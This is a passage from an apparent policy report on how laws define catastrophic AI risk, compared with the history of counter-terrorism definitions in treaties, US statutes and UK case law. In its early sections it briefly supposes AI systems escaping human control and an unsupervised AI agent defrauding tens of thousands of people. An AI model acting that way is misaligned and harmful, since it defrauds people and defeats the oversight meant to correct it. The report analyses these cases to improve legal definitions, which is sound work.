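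LawAI makes a related criticism, that under this wording a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report. The exact threshold matters less than this suggests, because hardly any forecast could distinguish a danger to 49 people from a danger to 51, and a sensible developer would treat them alike. The criticism is stronger for employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who warn the authorities of a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", and LawAI fears that they will stay silent if they cannot work out how much harm to expect. It adds that New York's existing whistleblower protections can apply to serious harm to even one person.

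Anthropic's bill has a stricter probability requirement. The government could block a model only if the risk is both foreseeable and imminent, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026. Independent evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then need a federal judge's order to block the model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous* also reports.

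It makes sense to set a higher bar for stopping a release than for requiring a published report, because stopping a release costs the company far more. But "imminent" is a poor test for misuse. An evaluator may find that a model gives workable instructions for spreading a deadly virus, but have no idea who will ask for them or when. The danger is serious and foreseeable, but whether it is imminent depends on what other people do. In a loss-of-control case, the evaluator may at least have the model's own behaviour as evidence. A bill could avoid the problem by requiring evidence that the harm could follow soon after release, rather than evidence of a particular plot.

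Inflation also gradually lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion will be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. SB 53's yearly review does not cover the threshold.

### One incident or many

The words "a single incident" can exclude harm that accumulates. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Similarly, if an unsupervised AI agent tricks 60,000 people out of $20,000 each over a year, it takes $1.2 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold. The July wording would have covered this as a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the enacted wording, the developer can argue that these were 60,000 separate incidents.

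Even for famous attacks, it can be hard to say how many incidents occurred. The anthrax letters went out in at least two batches about three weeks apart, so a lawyer could split their cost between two incidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance depended on the meaning of "occurrence", a word no vaguer than "incident". The leaseholder of the World Trade Center, Larry Silverstein, argued that two aircraft striking two towers were two occurrences, which would have doubled the maximum payment. In 2004, two juries reached different answers for different groups of insurers, largely because the policies used different wording.

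The single-incident condition keeps the definition from adding up scattered deaths linked to a widely used product. If a chatbot has 600 million users and contributes to the death of one in 10 million of them each year, it contributes to 60 deaths a year. A definition that added up such deaths could cover almost any product used on that scale, and "catastrophic" would no longer be limited to sudden disasters. However, SB 53's list of routes already excludes most harm of this kind, since the chatbot has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime on its own or escaped anyone's control. The July wording therefore seems better, because the single-incident condition does little more to prevent over-inclusion and leaves out long-running thefts and repeated attacks that do come by a listed route.

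Critics whom CalMatters cites object that the definition ignores environmental damage, disinformation, and AI systems that perpetuate sexism or racism. These harms can affect more people than many attacks do, but they build up through ordinary use, often without anyone intending them. Adding them would broaden the definition from catastrophe to all serious social harm. A separate reporting or licensing rule for each harm would probably address them better.

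### Naming the weapons

Developers have much less to forecast when a definition names specific weapons. A company can test whether its model gives expert-level help with sarin without estimating how many people someone might kill with it. To explain why some means are covered and others are not, the Assembly committee cites a recommendation from the governor's working group on AI that lawmakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The committee says a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while an advanced model could guide the same person through making one. SB 53 applies this reasoning by excluding information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from other sources.

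On this view, the omission of hijacked airliners is deliberate. The hijackers of 2001 needed flight training, money and box cutters, and a chatbot might have helped them little. But the argument depends on what AI can do when the law is drafted. A model that coordinated hundreds of explosive drones for one attacker would help a great deal, and SB 53 would not cover the attack if the attacker stayed in command, because explosives are not on the list and the attack would have human oversight.

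Some lists also include fewer weapons than others, for reasons that are not always clear. SB 53 names four kinds of weapon, while Anthropic's framework and the reported bill name only biological ones. According to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz has said he is working with two colleagues on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out both the sarin attack and NotPetya. Biological weapons may well be the greatest danger, since a disease can spread beyond its first victims. That is a good reason to require more testing for them, but not to exclude a chemical attack that has already killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

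The omission would matter more under a federal law that replaced state ones. Anthropic's bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. California, Illinois and New York all have their own safeguards. If the override took effect and the federal definitions were narrower, developers might no longer have to tell any authority about some of the risks SB 53 covers now. The bill is still an early, private draft, so its wording may change.

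A residual clause, which covers harms not specifically listed, could fill these gaps. SB 1047 included one for harms of comparable severity caused by any means. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing the bill, chiefly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. Courts might limit such a clause to harms resembling those from the listed weapons, as in *Begay*, but stating the severity threshold before the list would reduce that risk. Developers would still know from the list which abilities to test for.

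### Comparison with a known attack

"An attack on the scale of 11 September 2001" fails as a definition because the attacks had many features besides their scale. They killed nearly 3,000 people, destroyed famous buildings, cost tens of billions of dollars, involved hijackers with a political aim and were over in a morning. A cyberattack that costs $35 billion and kills nobody matches them in cost, and a poisoning that kills 3,000 people over ten months matches them in deaths, but the definition leaves unclear whether either is on the same scale. The phrase is still tempting to use because almost everyone understands it, while few people have a feeling for the difference between 50 casualties and 500, or between $1 billion and $10 billion.

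It would also set the threshold very high. If "on the scale of" means at least half as many deaths, the threshold would be about 1,500, which would exclude the other three attacks in the table. Using the anthrax letters as the comparison would set the threshold so low that any attack with five deaths would qualify, along with many ordinary crimes.

Past attacks are more useful for checking a draft law than for wording it. Legislators could decide which of the four attacks the law should cover if AI had contributed, then check whether the draft covers exactly those. Californian legislators would have found that the July threshold might exclude the Tokyo sarin attack, and members of Congress would find that the federal draft excludes it by naming only biological weapons. Drafters would also need hypothetical cases involving a contagious disease or a machine acting alone, since none of the four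 attacks involved either.

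## Counter-terrorism definitions written after particular attacks

Counter-terrorism law offers about 60 years of evidence on whether a definition drawn from one event covers the next. Since 1963, states have adopted 19 international instruments against terrorism. Most are sectoral treaties, which outlaw one kind of act, such as hijacking, without defining terrorism in general. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Congress passed a war authorization that names that date and an insurance law whose definition fitted the attackers.

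### One kind of act at a time

States could not agree on a definition of terrorism, so they turned to sectoral treaties against common terrorist methods. GlobaLex's *Defining Terrorism in International Law* describes how, from the 1960s to the 1990s, most states relied on these treaties and on ordinary criminal law. Many of the treaties followed a particular attack or series of attacks.

| Event | Treaty that followed | Years from event to entry into force | States that have joined, roughly |
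|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings to Dawson's Field, Jordan, September 1970 | Hague Convention on the seizure of aircraft, December 1970 | 1.1 | 185 |
| Bombing of a Swissair flight, February 1970 | Montreal Convention on aircraft sabotage, September 1971 | 2.9 | 190 |
| Attacks on Rome and Vienna airports, December 1985 | Montreal Protocol on airports, February 1988 | 3.6 | 175 |
| Seizure of the *Achille Lauro*, October 1985 | Rome Convention on the safety of ships, March 1988 | 6.4 | 165 |
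| Bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, December 1988 | Montreal Convention on plastic explosives, March 1991 | 9.5 | 155 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention on civil aviation, September 2010 | 16.8 | 50 |

The Hague Convention came so quickly because hijackings had been frequent since 1968 and a draft already existed. Some later treaties also needed more ratifications to take effect (35 for plastic explosives, ten for hijacking). But states sometimes acted without waiting for an attack, adopting treaties on nuclear material in 1980 and nuclear terrorism in 2005 although no terrorist had ever set off a nuclear weapon.

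The treaties against violent acts work in much the same way. Each describes an offence that every member state must make a serious crime. A member state where a suspect is found must either extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors. The description of the offence needs to be clear because police and judges in countries with different legal systems have to recognise the same crime.

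### The *Achille Lauro*

On 7 October 1985, four members of the Palestine Liberation Front who had boarded the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in Genoa as passengers seized it off Egypt. They demanded that Israel release 50 Palestinian prisoners. The next day they shot Leon Klinghoffer, a 69-year-old American who used a wheelchair, and had his body thrown overboard. They surrendered on 9 October in return for a promise of safe passage from Egypt. American fighter jets forced the Egyptian airliner carrying them to land in Sicily, where Italian police arrested them. Italy let the group's leader, Abu Abbas, leave for Yugoslavia, and an Italian court later sentenced him to life in prison in his absence.

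President Reagan called the seizure piracy, and American prosecutors included piracy in their charges. The label was attractive because any state may punish pirates. But the 1958 Convention on the High Seas defines piracy on the high seas as violence "for private ends" by the people on one ship against another ship (the definition is reproduced in the Peace Palace Library's *Pirates, Buccaneers and Privateers*). The hijackers were already aboard the ship they seized, so there was no second ship, and their aims were political.

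Lawyers disagree about whether "private ends" excludes political aims or only means that no state authorised the violence. Marciniak discusses both this phrase and the two-ship requirement as problems in the modern law of piracy. In 2013 an American appeals court took the broader view and held that activists who attacked Japanese whaling ships could be pirates, even though they wanted to protect whales rather than make money. Under that reading, the *Achille Lauro* hijackers' motive would not rule out piracy, but the hijacking would still not qualify because it involved only one ship.

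After the *Achille Lauro* hijacking, Italy, Egypt and Austria proposed a new treaty, which states adopted in Rome on 10 March 1988. *SUA Treaties*, from the UN's shipping agency (IMO), lists the acts it covers, including seizing a ship by force, violence against people on board and placing a device likely to destroy the ship. The offence does not depend on the attacker's motive or on the involvement of a second ship. The drafters left out most of what was peculiar to the hijacking and defined the offence by conduct, which makes it a functional criterion in this report's terms.

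Because of that choice, the convention covered events that nobody had in mind in 1988. In 2002 a cook on a fishing vessel in the Pacific killed the captain and first mate and took control of the ship. He had no political aim and had not come from another ship, but an American court convicted him under the law that implements the convention. In 2008 the UN Security Council cited the convention as a basis for prosecuting Somali pirates. In *The MS Achille Lauro Hijacking*, Haines (2021) sees evidence that the new law could become far more useful than the old law of piracy.

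The convention still had gaps. It excludes warships, so it did not apply when suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000 and killed 17 American sailors. It also treated ships mainly as targets. Amendments adopted in 2005 added offences for using a ship as a weapon and for transporting biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

The missing definition also mattered less in 1985 than it may seem. A 1979 treaty already outlawed taking hostages to force a government to act, and Egypt had joined it in 1981. There was therefore a strong case that Egypt breached the treaty by offering the hijackers safe passage instead of extraditing or prosecuting them. Egypt said it had not known of the murder when it made the offer. A treaty on ships would not have prevented a government from making the same choice.

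### Aircraft as weapons

The older treaties covered much of what happened on 11 September 2001. The Hague Convention outlawed seizing the four airliners, and the Montreal Convention outlawed destroying them. But neither had a separate offence of using an aircraft to kill people on the ground. For example, a pilot who sprayed poison over a city from his own crop duster would have neither seized nor destroyed an aircraft.

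The Beijing Convention fills this gap by making it an offence to use a civil aircraft to cause death, serious injury or serious damage, or to release a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon from one. The gain is modest, given that the treaty entered into force almost 17 years after the attacks. It is also less useful to prosecutors than the Hague Convention because it has only about 50 members, so a suspect can more easily find a country that has not joined.

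The Beijing Protocol, adopted with the Beijing Convention in 2010, may matter more for new kinds of attack. The Hague Convention applies only to a hijacker "on board" the aircraft, as the hijackers of 1970 were. Someone who took over the controls from the ground would not have met that definition. The drafters of the protocol used an overdue revision to remove those words and cover seizure by "any technological means", although no terrorist was known to have hijacked an airliner remotely by then.

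### What the treaties achieved in court

Nobody seems to keep a complete count of prosecutions under these treaties, but several well-known cases depended on them. Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, hijacked a Jordanian airliner in Beirut in 1985. Two years later, American agents lured him onto a boat in the Mediterranean and arrested him. The United States could try him partly because its laws implementing the treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking covered offences committed abroad.

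The case of Ramzi Yousef is better evidence for narrow definitions. His bomb on a Tokyo-bound Philippine airliner killed a Japanese passenger in December 1994. In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), an American appeals court refused to treat terrorism as a crime that every state may punish, partly because states had not agreed on a definition. It still upheld his conviction for the airliner bombing, because the Montreal Convention defined that offence and required member states to act against suspects they found.

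But agreement on the offence doesn't guarantee that a state will hand over a suspect. When the United States and Britain accused two Libyans of the Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people, Libya argued that it could meet its obligations under the Montreal Convention by prosecuting the men itself. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but Libya didn't hand the men over until 1999, for trial by a Scottish court in the Netherlands, which convicted one of them in 2001. Letting a state choose between extradition and prosecution works poorly when its own government may have been behind the attack.

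### The search for a general definition

In October 1934 an assassin killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, in Marseille. France asked Italy to extradite two suspected organisers, but an Italian court refused because it considered the offence political. France then proposed a treaty through the League of Nations.

The resulting convention of 1937 defined terrorism as criminal acts "directed against a State" and meant to create "a state of terror" among particular people, a group or the public. The list of acts that states had to punish began with attacks on heads of state, their spouses and public officials. Although the definition was general, one assassination strongly influenced it. It would not cover an attack meant to terrify a religious minority if the attack was not directed against a state. It also relied on the word "terror" without defining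 it. Twenty-four states signed the convention, but only India ratified it, and it never took effect.

Ben Saul, an Australian legal scholar who is now the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, notes that most terrorist acts are already ordinary crimes such as murder and arson. He argues that terrorism is still worth a general definition of its own because it also attacks human rights, peaceful politics and international security. A sectoral treaty cannot express that difference. Under the Hague Convention, a man who hijacks an airliner to escape a dictatorship commits the same offence as one who does so to frighten a population.

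India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996. By the early 2000s, negotiators had largely settled its central definition: a person commits the offence by intentionally causing death, serious injury or serious damage in order to intimidate a population or force a government or international organisation to act. But the negotiators could not agree on who should be exempt. The draft in a United Nations report (2013) contains articles 1 to 27 except article 3, which was to set out the exemptions. Rival proposals for that article differ by only a few words.

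| Question | Text proposed by the coordinator of the talks | Text proposed by Islamic states |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts in an armed conflict are exempt? | Those of "armed forces" | Those of "the parties", including under foreign occupation |
| When are a state's soldiers on official duty exempt? | When other international law "governs" their acts | When their acts are "in conformity with" international law |

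An armed group fighting an occupying army has a better claim to be a party to the conflict than to be armed forces, so the right-hand text exempts it more clearly. That text could also class soldiers who unlawfully bomb civilians as terrorists, while the left-hand text leaves them to the law of war. Governments read both versions with particular conflicts in mind, especially those in Palestine and Kashmir, so the general wording hasn't ended the argument over known cases.

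*Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group* (Pieris, 2024) records that delegates again insisted on distinguishing terrorism from the right of peoples to self-determination. Pieris, a Sri Lankan diplomat, also offered a compromise definition. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* reports that the working group met only twice in 2025, and that states then agreed to set it up again in 2026. Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reports that on 1 July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a wider counter-terrorism text, which urged governments to "make every effort" to finish the terrorism convention. Delegates discussed the subject again in October, but the United Nations had recorded no agreement by early November.

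After 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered states to make terrorist acts serious crimes without defining terrorism, so each government wrote its own general definition. The delay in agreeing on a common definition thus left governments with too much discretion, whereas sectoral treaties leave them with too little. ACHRS's *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026) summarises a report in which Saul links vague national definitions to abuses of rights. According to Fuhrer's *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (2026), the report recommends an updated model definition.

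### A list and a general clause against terrorist financing

The Terrorist Financing Convention of 1999 did contain a general definition of terrorism, though only to outlaw the financing of attacks. It covers financing the offences in nine treaties listed in an annex, including those on hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing. It also covers financing any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or others not taking an active part in an armed conflict, when the act's purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting.

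The general clause covers attacks that the annex misses. In 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. No treaty in the annex outlaws mass shootings as such, and the treaty on bombings covers explosives and similar devices, not rifles. The general clause would have applied to anyone who knowingly paid for the attack, even if it had never been carried out, because providing or collecting the money is enough.

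The wording on armed conflict probably helped states agree, since it largely excludes attacks on soldiers who are fighting. Egypt, Jordan and Syria still declared that they would not treat armed resistance to occupation as terrorism, and other governments objected. Only four states had joined by 11 September 2001, but the Security Council then urged all states to join. About 190 now have, including Iran, which told the United Nations that it had acceded in October 2025.

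In 2002 Canada's Supreme Court also used the clause outside financing, to interpret the word "terrorism" in an immigration law that did not define it. But broad wording in one part of a treaty doesn't prevent courts from reading other parts narrowly. In 2024 the International Court of Justice held that "funds" in the treaty covered money and financial assets but not weapons, so Ukraine could not use the treaty against Russia for supplying arms to groups in eastern Ukraine.

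### The war authorization that names one attack

Congress approved the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) on 14 September 2001, and President George W. Bush signed it four days later. It allows the president to use force against those he determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks of 11 September, or harboured those who did. The force must be meant to prevent further terrorism by the same nations, organisations or people. The limit to one event was deliberate, since Congress had rejected a White House request for open-ended power against other terrorist groups, according to Human Rights First's *Statement for the Record*.

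Presidents have interpreted the authorization to cover groups other than al-Qaeda. According to the Congressional Research Service, they reasoned that the authorization covers al-Qaeda because it carried out the attacks, and that the law of war also lets a state fight armed groups that join its enemy in the conflict. They concluded that the authorization covers these "associated forces" too, although the phrase appears nowhere in its text. The International Crisis Group traces the theory to court cases over prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and says the Obama administration then applied it to groups in Yemen and Somalia. In 2011 Congress used the phrase in a law on detention, which gave the theory some support.

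Al-Shabaab, the Somali group, emerged around 2006. Krass (2023), then the Defense Department's top lawyer, described it to Congress as "an associated force of al-Qa'ida". Islamic State (ISIS) could hardly be called al-Qaeda's ally, because al-Qaeda disowned it in February 2014 and the two groups then fought each other. The administration argued instead that ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which the authorization already covered, and that a quarrel between jihadist leaders could not end the president's power to fight it. An army captain challenged this reading in court, but a judge dismissed his case in 2016 without deciding whether it was correct.

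On 25 December 2025, more than 24 years after the September 11 attacks, American forces struck ISIS sites in north-western Nigeria. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) cites the 2001 authorization as a legal basis for the strikes, though its opening summary also lists Nigeria among operations under the president's own constitutional powers. It records "no change" in the authorization's scope.

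Supporters can reasonably argue that enemies split, merge and change their names, so a law that covered only the organisation as it stood in September 2001 would soon have been useless. Some link to the original enemy also remains necessary. The same White House report cites the president's constitutional powers, not the AUMF, as the authority for strikes on alleged drug traffickers' boats, even though the government had designated their organisations as terrorists.

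But the extended reading lost much of the clarity that naming an event was supposed to provide. An ordinary reader can find out who attacked the United States on 11 September, but deciding which groups are "associated" takes intelligence about how they work together. A group that merely shares al-Qaeda's beliefs does not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon kept its list of associated forces secret in 2013. For a time, the public could not learn which groups the definition covered.

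### Insurance against foreign terrorists

Insurers paid out more than $30 billion for the September 11 attacks, and many then stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought them back by committing the federal government to share very large losses. Before the government pays, the Treasury Secretary must certify the event as an act of terrorism, with the agreement of other officials. Under the original definition, the attacker had to be acting "on behalf of any foreign person or foreign interest".

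The 2001 hijackings met that condition, but the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which an American, Timothy McVeigh, killed 168 people, did not. Congress could have seen the gap from that attack, which was only seven years old. The condition also made insurance depend on a criminal investigation. In 2002 nobody could say whether the anthrax letters of the previous autumn had a foreign sponsor, and the FBI did not publicly identify its suspect, an American scientist, until 2008.

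In July 2005 four men who had grown up in Britain killed 52 people in London, which strengthened the case against separating foreign from domestic terrorism. Repairing a damaged office building costs the same whoever sent the bomber, and insurers cannot easily price a policy whose cover depends on the bomber's foreign contacts. Congress removed the requirement for a foreign connection when it extended the insurance programme in December 2007.

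The Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260. The two brothers responsible had lived in the United States for about a decade, and investigators found no foreign group that had directed them. The original definition would probably have excluded the attack. The amended definition did not exclude it, but the Treasury never certified it as an act of terrorism.

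The likely reason is a separate rule that the Secretary cannot certify an event unless losses in the kinds of insurance the act covers exceed $5 million. Boston's appear to have been well below that, because most of the insured cost was medical and the act does not cover health insurance. Certification would have brought no federal money anyway, since payments at the time began only when the industry's losses exceeded $100 million. It could also have hurt local businesses, because many policies excluded certified acts of terrorism unless the customer had paid for extra cover.

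An insurance law can reasonably exclude an attack that puts no strain on insurers. The financial threshold therefore served the law's purpose, even though leaving the bombing uncertified looked odd after President Obama had publicly called it an act of terror. The foreign-link requirement was a fault because it had little to do with that purpose.

### Why some definitions left gaps and others stretched

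The treaties and the insurance act mostly left gaps that governments had to fill with new texts, whereas the AUMF came to be applied more broadly without any amendment. Much of this difference is probably due to who applied each definition. A prosecutor who relies on a treaty offence has to persuade a judge, and courts are reluctant to punish people under doubtful wording. Under the AUMF, the president wanted the power and also decided how far it went, and no court made a final ruling on whether it covered ISIS.

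A company usually benefits from reading its own reporting duty narrowly, so a duty tied to a named AI incident would be more likely to leave gaps than to expand as the AUMF did.

How long the wording lasted also depended on which features of an event drafters copied. The ban on seizing ships by force still applied when an angry cook seized one, because it depended on what he did. The requirement of a foreign sponsor lasted only five years. Drafters can learn from an attack which conduct to prohibit without assuming that the next attacker will share the first one's nationality, motive or position.

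Despite their gaps, the sectoral treaties gave police and courts rules to apply while the wider negotiations continued. States acted against hijackers in 1970 without waiting for a complete definition of terrorism, which they still have not agreed on.

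## General definitions of terrorism in national law

The United Kingdom adopted a general definition of terrorism in 2000, when talks on a comprehensive treaty were still in their early years. The definition uses functional criteria and does not name or copy any past attack. British courts and official reviewers have had 25 years to assess whether those criteria cover only what they were meant to cover.

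### Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000

Earlier British law called terrorism "the use of violence for political ends". The explanatory notes to the Terrorism Act 2000 justify a wider test on the grounds that terrorists may have religious or ideological motives and can endanger people without violence, for example by cutting off water or disrupting an important computer system. The current version of section 1 of the Act has three elements.

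| Element | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Action | Using or threatening serious violence against a person, serious damage to property, danger to someone else's life, a serious risk to public health or safety, or serious disruption of an electronic system |
| Design | An aim to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it |
| Cause | The purpose of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause |

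An act normally has to meet all three, but the design element falls away if the attacker uses firearms or explosives. In short, terrorism is

action **and** cause **and** (design **or** firearms or explosives).

The exception ensures that the definition covers assassinations, since a killer may want one person dead without trying to influence or frighten anybody else.

Peaceful political action meets two of the three elements of the UK definition, since it advances a political cause and aims to influence the government. If nurses went on strike to keep the health service in public hands and emergency wards closed, the strike would also create a serious risk to public health, so on a literal reading it would be terrorism. Lord Lloyd, a judge who reviewed the law for the government in 1996, had suggested "intimidate or coerce", which would have excluded most strikes, but Parliament chose "influence"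 for actions aimed at governments.

Parliament has since changed the three elements twice, broadening them each time. In 2006 it added actions aimed at bodies such as the United Nations, as the Home Office's *The Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) explains, and in 2008 it added racial causes.

### Insurgents and leaked files

In February 2011 a London jury convicted Mohammed Gul, a law student, of disseminating terrorist publications, and he received a five-year prison sentence. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Gul* (2012), he had uploaded videos that prosecutors said encouraged terrorism. Some showed insurgents attacking coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The jurors asked whether such attacks were terrorism, and the judge told them they were.

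Gul argued that fighting a foreign army in a war is not terrorism, but the UK Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in October 2013. A roadside bomb that hits a patrol is serious violence in a political cause, and nothing in section 1 exempts it. According to the court's press summary, published by The National Archives, the wording was deliberately wide because terrorism might take unpredictable forms. On the same literal reading, British soldiers fighting abroad might also be committing terrorism.

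The government answered that prosecutors would not bring absurd cases, since most charges under the Act need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions or, in some cases, the Attorney General. The judges called it undesirable in principle to create a very broad offence and rely on prosecutors to limit it, because Parliament would be handing part of its lawmaking to an unelected official and people could not tell in advance whether the authorities would treat them as criminals. They were also concerned that police and border officers have intrusive powers based on the same definition. Greene's *The Quest for a Satisfactory Definition of Terrorism* considers the rejection of the government's argument potentially far-reaching. The judges still upheld Gul's conviction.

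Two months before that ruling, police at Heathrow stopped David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald. He was carrying encrypted files that Edward Snowden had taken from American intelligence. They held him for almost nine hours under a power that ICLR's *R (Miranda) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes as letting officers question travellers to determine whether they appear to be concerned in terrorism. The Security Service had told the police that releasing the files would endanger lives and was meant to influence a government for a political cause. On that view, carrying the files met all three elements, although nobody involved was planning violence.

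The High Court upheld the stop in 2014 on a literal reading of the definition. On appeal, according to the law blog Head of Legal, Miranda's barrister gave the example of junior doctors who would be terrorists on this reading if a sign they put up to protest against health policy accidentally endangered a passer-by. According to another post on the blog, government counsel replied that the definition had to be wide because terrorism changes, and that requiring a guilty state of mind would upset the whole Act.

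The Court of Appeal's *Regina (David Miranda) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2016) rejected the literal reading, holding that endangering life is terrorism only if the person intends the danger or is reckless about it. The junior doctors therefore fall outside the definition. A journalist who publishes a file knowing that it might expose an agent has less protection, because doing so could be reckless. The court found the stop lawful but held that the power lacked effective protection for journalists, as the New Law Journal's *Court rules Terrorism Act does not give journalists enough protection* (2016) reported.

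### Proposals to narrow the definition

An independent reviewer examines British terrorism law and reports to ministers and Parliament. Lord Carlile, who held the post until 2011, published a report on the definition of terrorism in 2007. The government adopted his proposal that the law should cover racial causes, but rejected his proposal that an act aimed at a government should count as terrorism only if it was meant to intimidate.

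His successor, David Anderson, called the definition "remarkably broad – absurdly so in some cases". One of his examples was a campaigner who objects to vaccination on religious grounds and whose words might create a serious risk to public health. In 2014 he too proposed replacing "influence" with a stricter word. The Supreme Court had said in *Gul* that his concerns deserved serious consideration, but Parliament did not change the word.

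An independent commission chaired by Declan Morgan, formerly Northern Ireland's most senior judge, went further in November 2025. Under its proposal, actions aimed at a government would count as terrorism only if they were meant to coerce, compel or subvert it. Property damage, by then the most disputed part of the definition, would count only if it seriously endangered life, national security or public safety, or involved arson, firearms or explosives.

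### Property damage and Palestine Action

Palestine Action, a group founded in 2020, broke into and damaged the premises of companies linked to Israel's arms trade, mainly the defence firm Elbit Systems UK. The Home Secretary may, with Parliament's approval, ban an organisation she believes is "concerned in terrorism". The ban on Palestine Action took effect on 5 July 2025, about two weeks after activists sprayed paint on two military aircraft at an air force base.

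The High Court's *R (Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) records that police counted 385 actions by the group since 2020. Officials assessed only three as terrorism, each because of serious damage to property. The Act sets no threshold for serious damage. Officials put the cost of the earliest of the three incidents at more than £1 million, and the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) mentions two incidents in 2024 that also passed that figure. Officials separately counted 28 actions since August 2024 that caused "significant" damage, so the number classed as terrorism may depend heavily on how "significant" differs from "serious". They knew of no earlier ban on an organisation because of serious property damage.

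Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, challenged the ban. In February 2026 the High Court found the ban disproportionate because the group's terrorist acts had not yet reached a scale that justified it. The court left the ban in force during the appeal. Liberty, a civil liberties group, calls the property-damage test a low bar and notes that the judges did not say what share of terrorist acts would have justified a ban. In June the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Its *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) acknowledges that the ban may have a "chilling effect" on lawful protest, but gives more weight to the growing seriousness of the attacks and to the Home Secretary's judgement of future risk.

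Ammori's appeal to the Supreme Court rests on the narrow ground that the Home Office failed to follow its own criteria, according to The Times of Israel's *UK’s top court mulls appeal against terrorism label for Palestine Action group*. The judges heard the appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and deferred their decision, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported. UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case* reported later that month that the ruling was still pending. The court may say little about the definition of terrorism, since Ammori has never challenged the assessment that the group was "concerned in terrorism".

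That assessment has effects well beyond the three break-ins. Once a group is banned, inviting support for it can lead to up to 14 years in prison. By June, police had arrested more than 3,300 people, some for holding a sign, and prosecutors had charged more than 700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026). Judges can also apply the definition at sentencing without a jury. An opinion column, the Cyprus Mail's *The freedom to support Palestine* (2026), describes a case in which four members received heavier sentences for criminal damage because the judge found a connection with terrorism, although they faced no terrorism charge.

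The narrower definitions would probably not have changed the assessment. Carlile's wording would still have covered intimidation of the public or a section of it, and the High Court found that the group meant to intimidate businesses. Morgan's commission would have required a danger to life, national security or public safety, but the Glasgow attack damaged submarine parts, and in Bristol someone struck a police officer with a sledgehammer. The narrower wordings would do more to protect campaigners who cause no damage.

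### The Southport killings

On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. The attack met the action element. Police found that he had made the poison ricin and kept an al-Qaeda training manual, but they found no evidence that he was advancing any cause. Prosecutors therefore did not treat the killings as terrorism, but he pleaded guilty to possessing the manual, which is an offence under the Terrorism Act whatever the owner's purpose.

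The lack of a terrorism label made little difference to his punishment, since the judge set a minimum term of 52 years, but it mattered more before the attack. Between 2019 and 2021, teachers referred him three times to Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of becoming terrorists. Officials closed the case each time, and a later review found that they had put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology.

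In January 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, said that terrorism had changed and that the law might have to change too. In March Jonathan Hall, the current reviewer, advised against widening the definition. He considered it already broad, and many offences depend on it. If terrorism included extreme violence not meant to advance a cause, people who swapped violent war footage could be guilty of encouraging terrorism. Hall also expected a wider definition to lead to prosecutions of people who were not terrorists in any ordinary sense.

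Hall found the real gap in the law on preparation. Someone who prepares an act of terrorism can go to prison for life, however early the police step in. If the planner is not acting to advance a cause, prosecutors usually have to prove an attempt, which requires more than preparation, or a conspiracy, which requires a second person. Hall proposed a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people, whatever the motive, also with a maximum sentence of life.

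Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, said in August 2025 that the government would close the gap. Parliament had not created Hall's offence by the end of that year. The Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, contained a narrower offence of having a weapon with intent to use it for unlawful violence. This offence would not cover someone who had made detailed plans but had not yet acquired a weapon.

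Hall's solution seems right. The cause element separates terrorism from other violence, and removing it because of one terrible case would have changed every power that relies on it. A separate offence can cover conduct that falls outside the definition without changing those powers.

### Pressure cookers as weapons of mass destruction

American federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a crime in itself, so prosecutors rely on more specific offences. One of these, section 2332a of title 18 of the United States Code, enacted in 1994, punishes the use of a "weapon of mass destruction". The term covers poisonous chemicals, biological agents, dangerous radiation and "any destructive device", which federal firearms law defines to include any explosive or incendiary bomb, grenade or mine.

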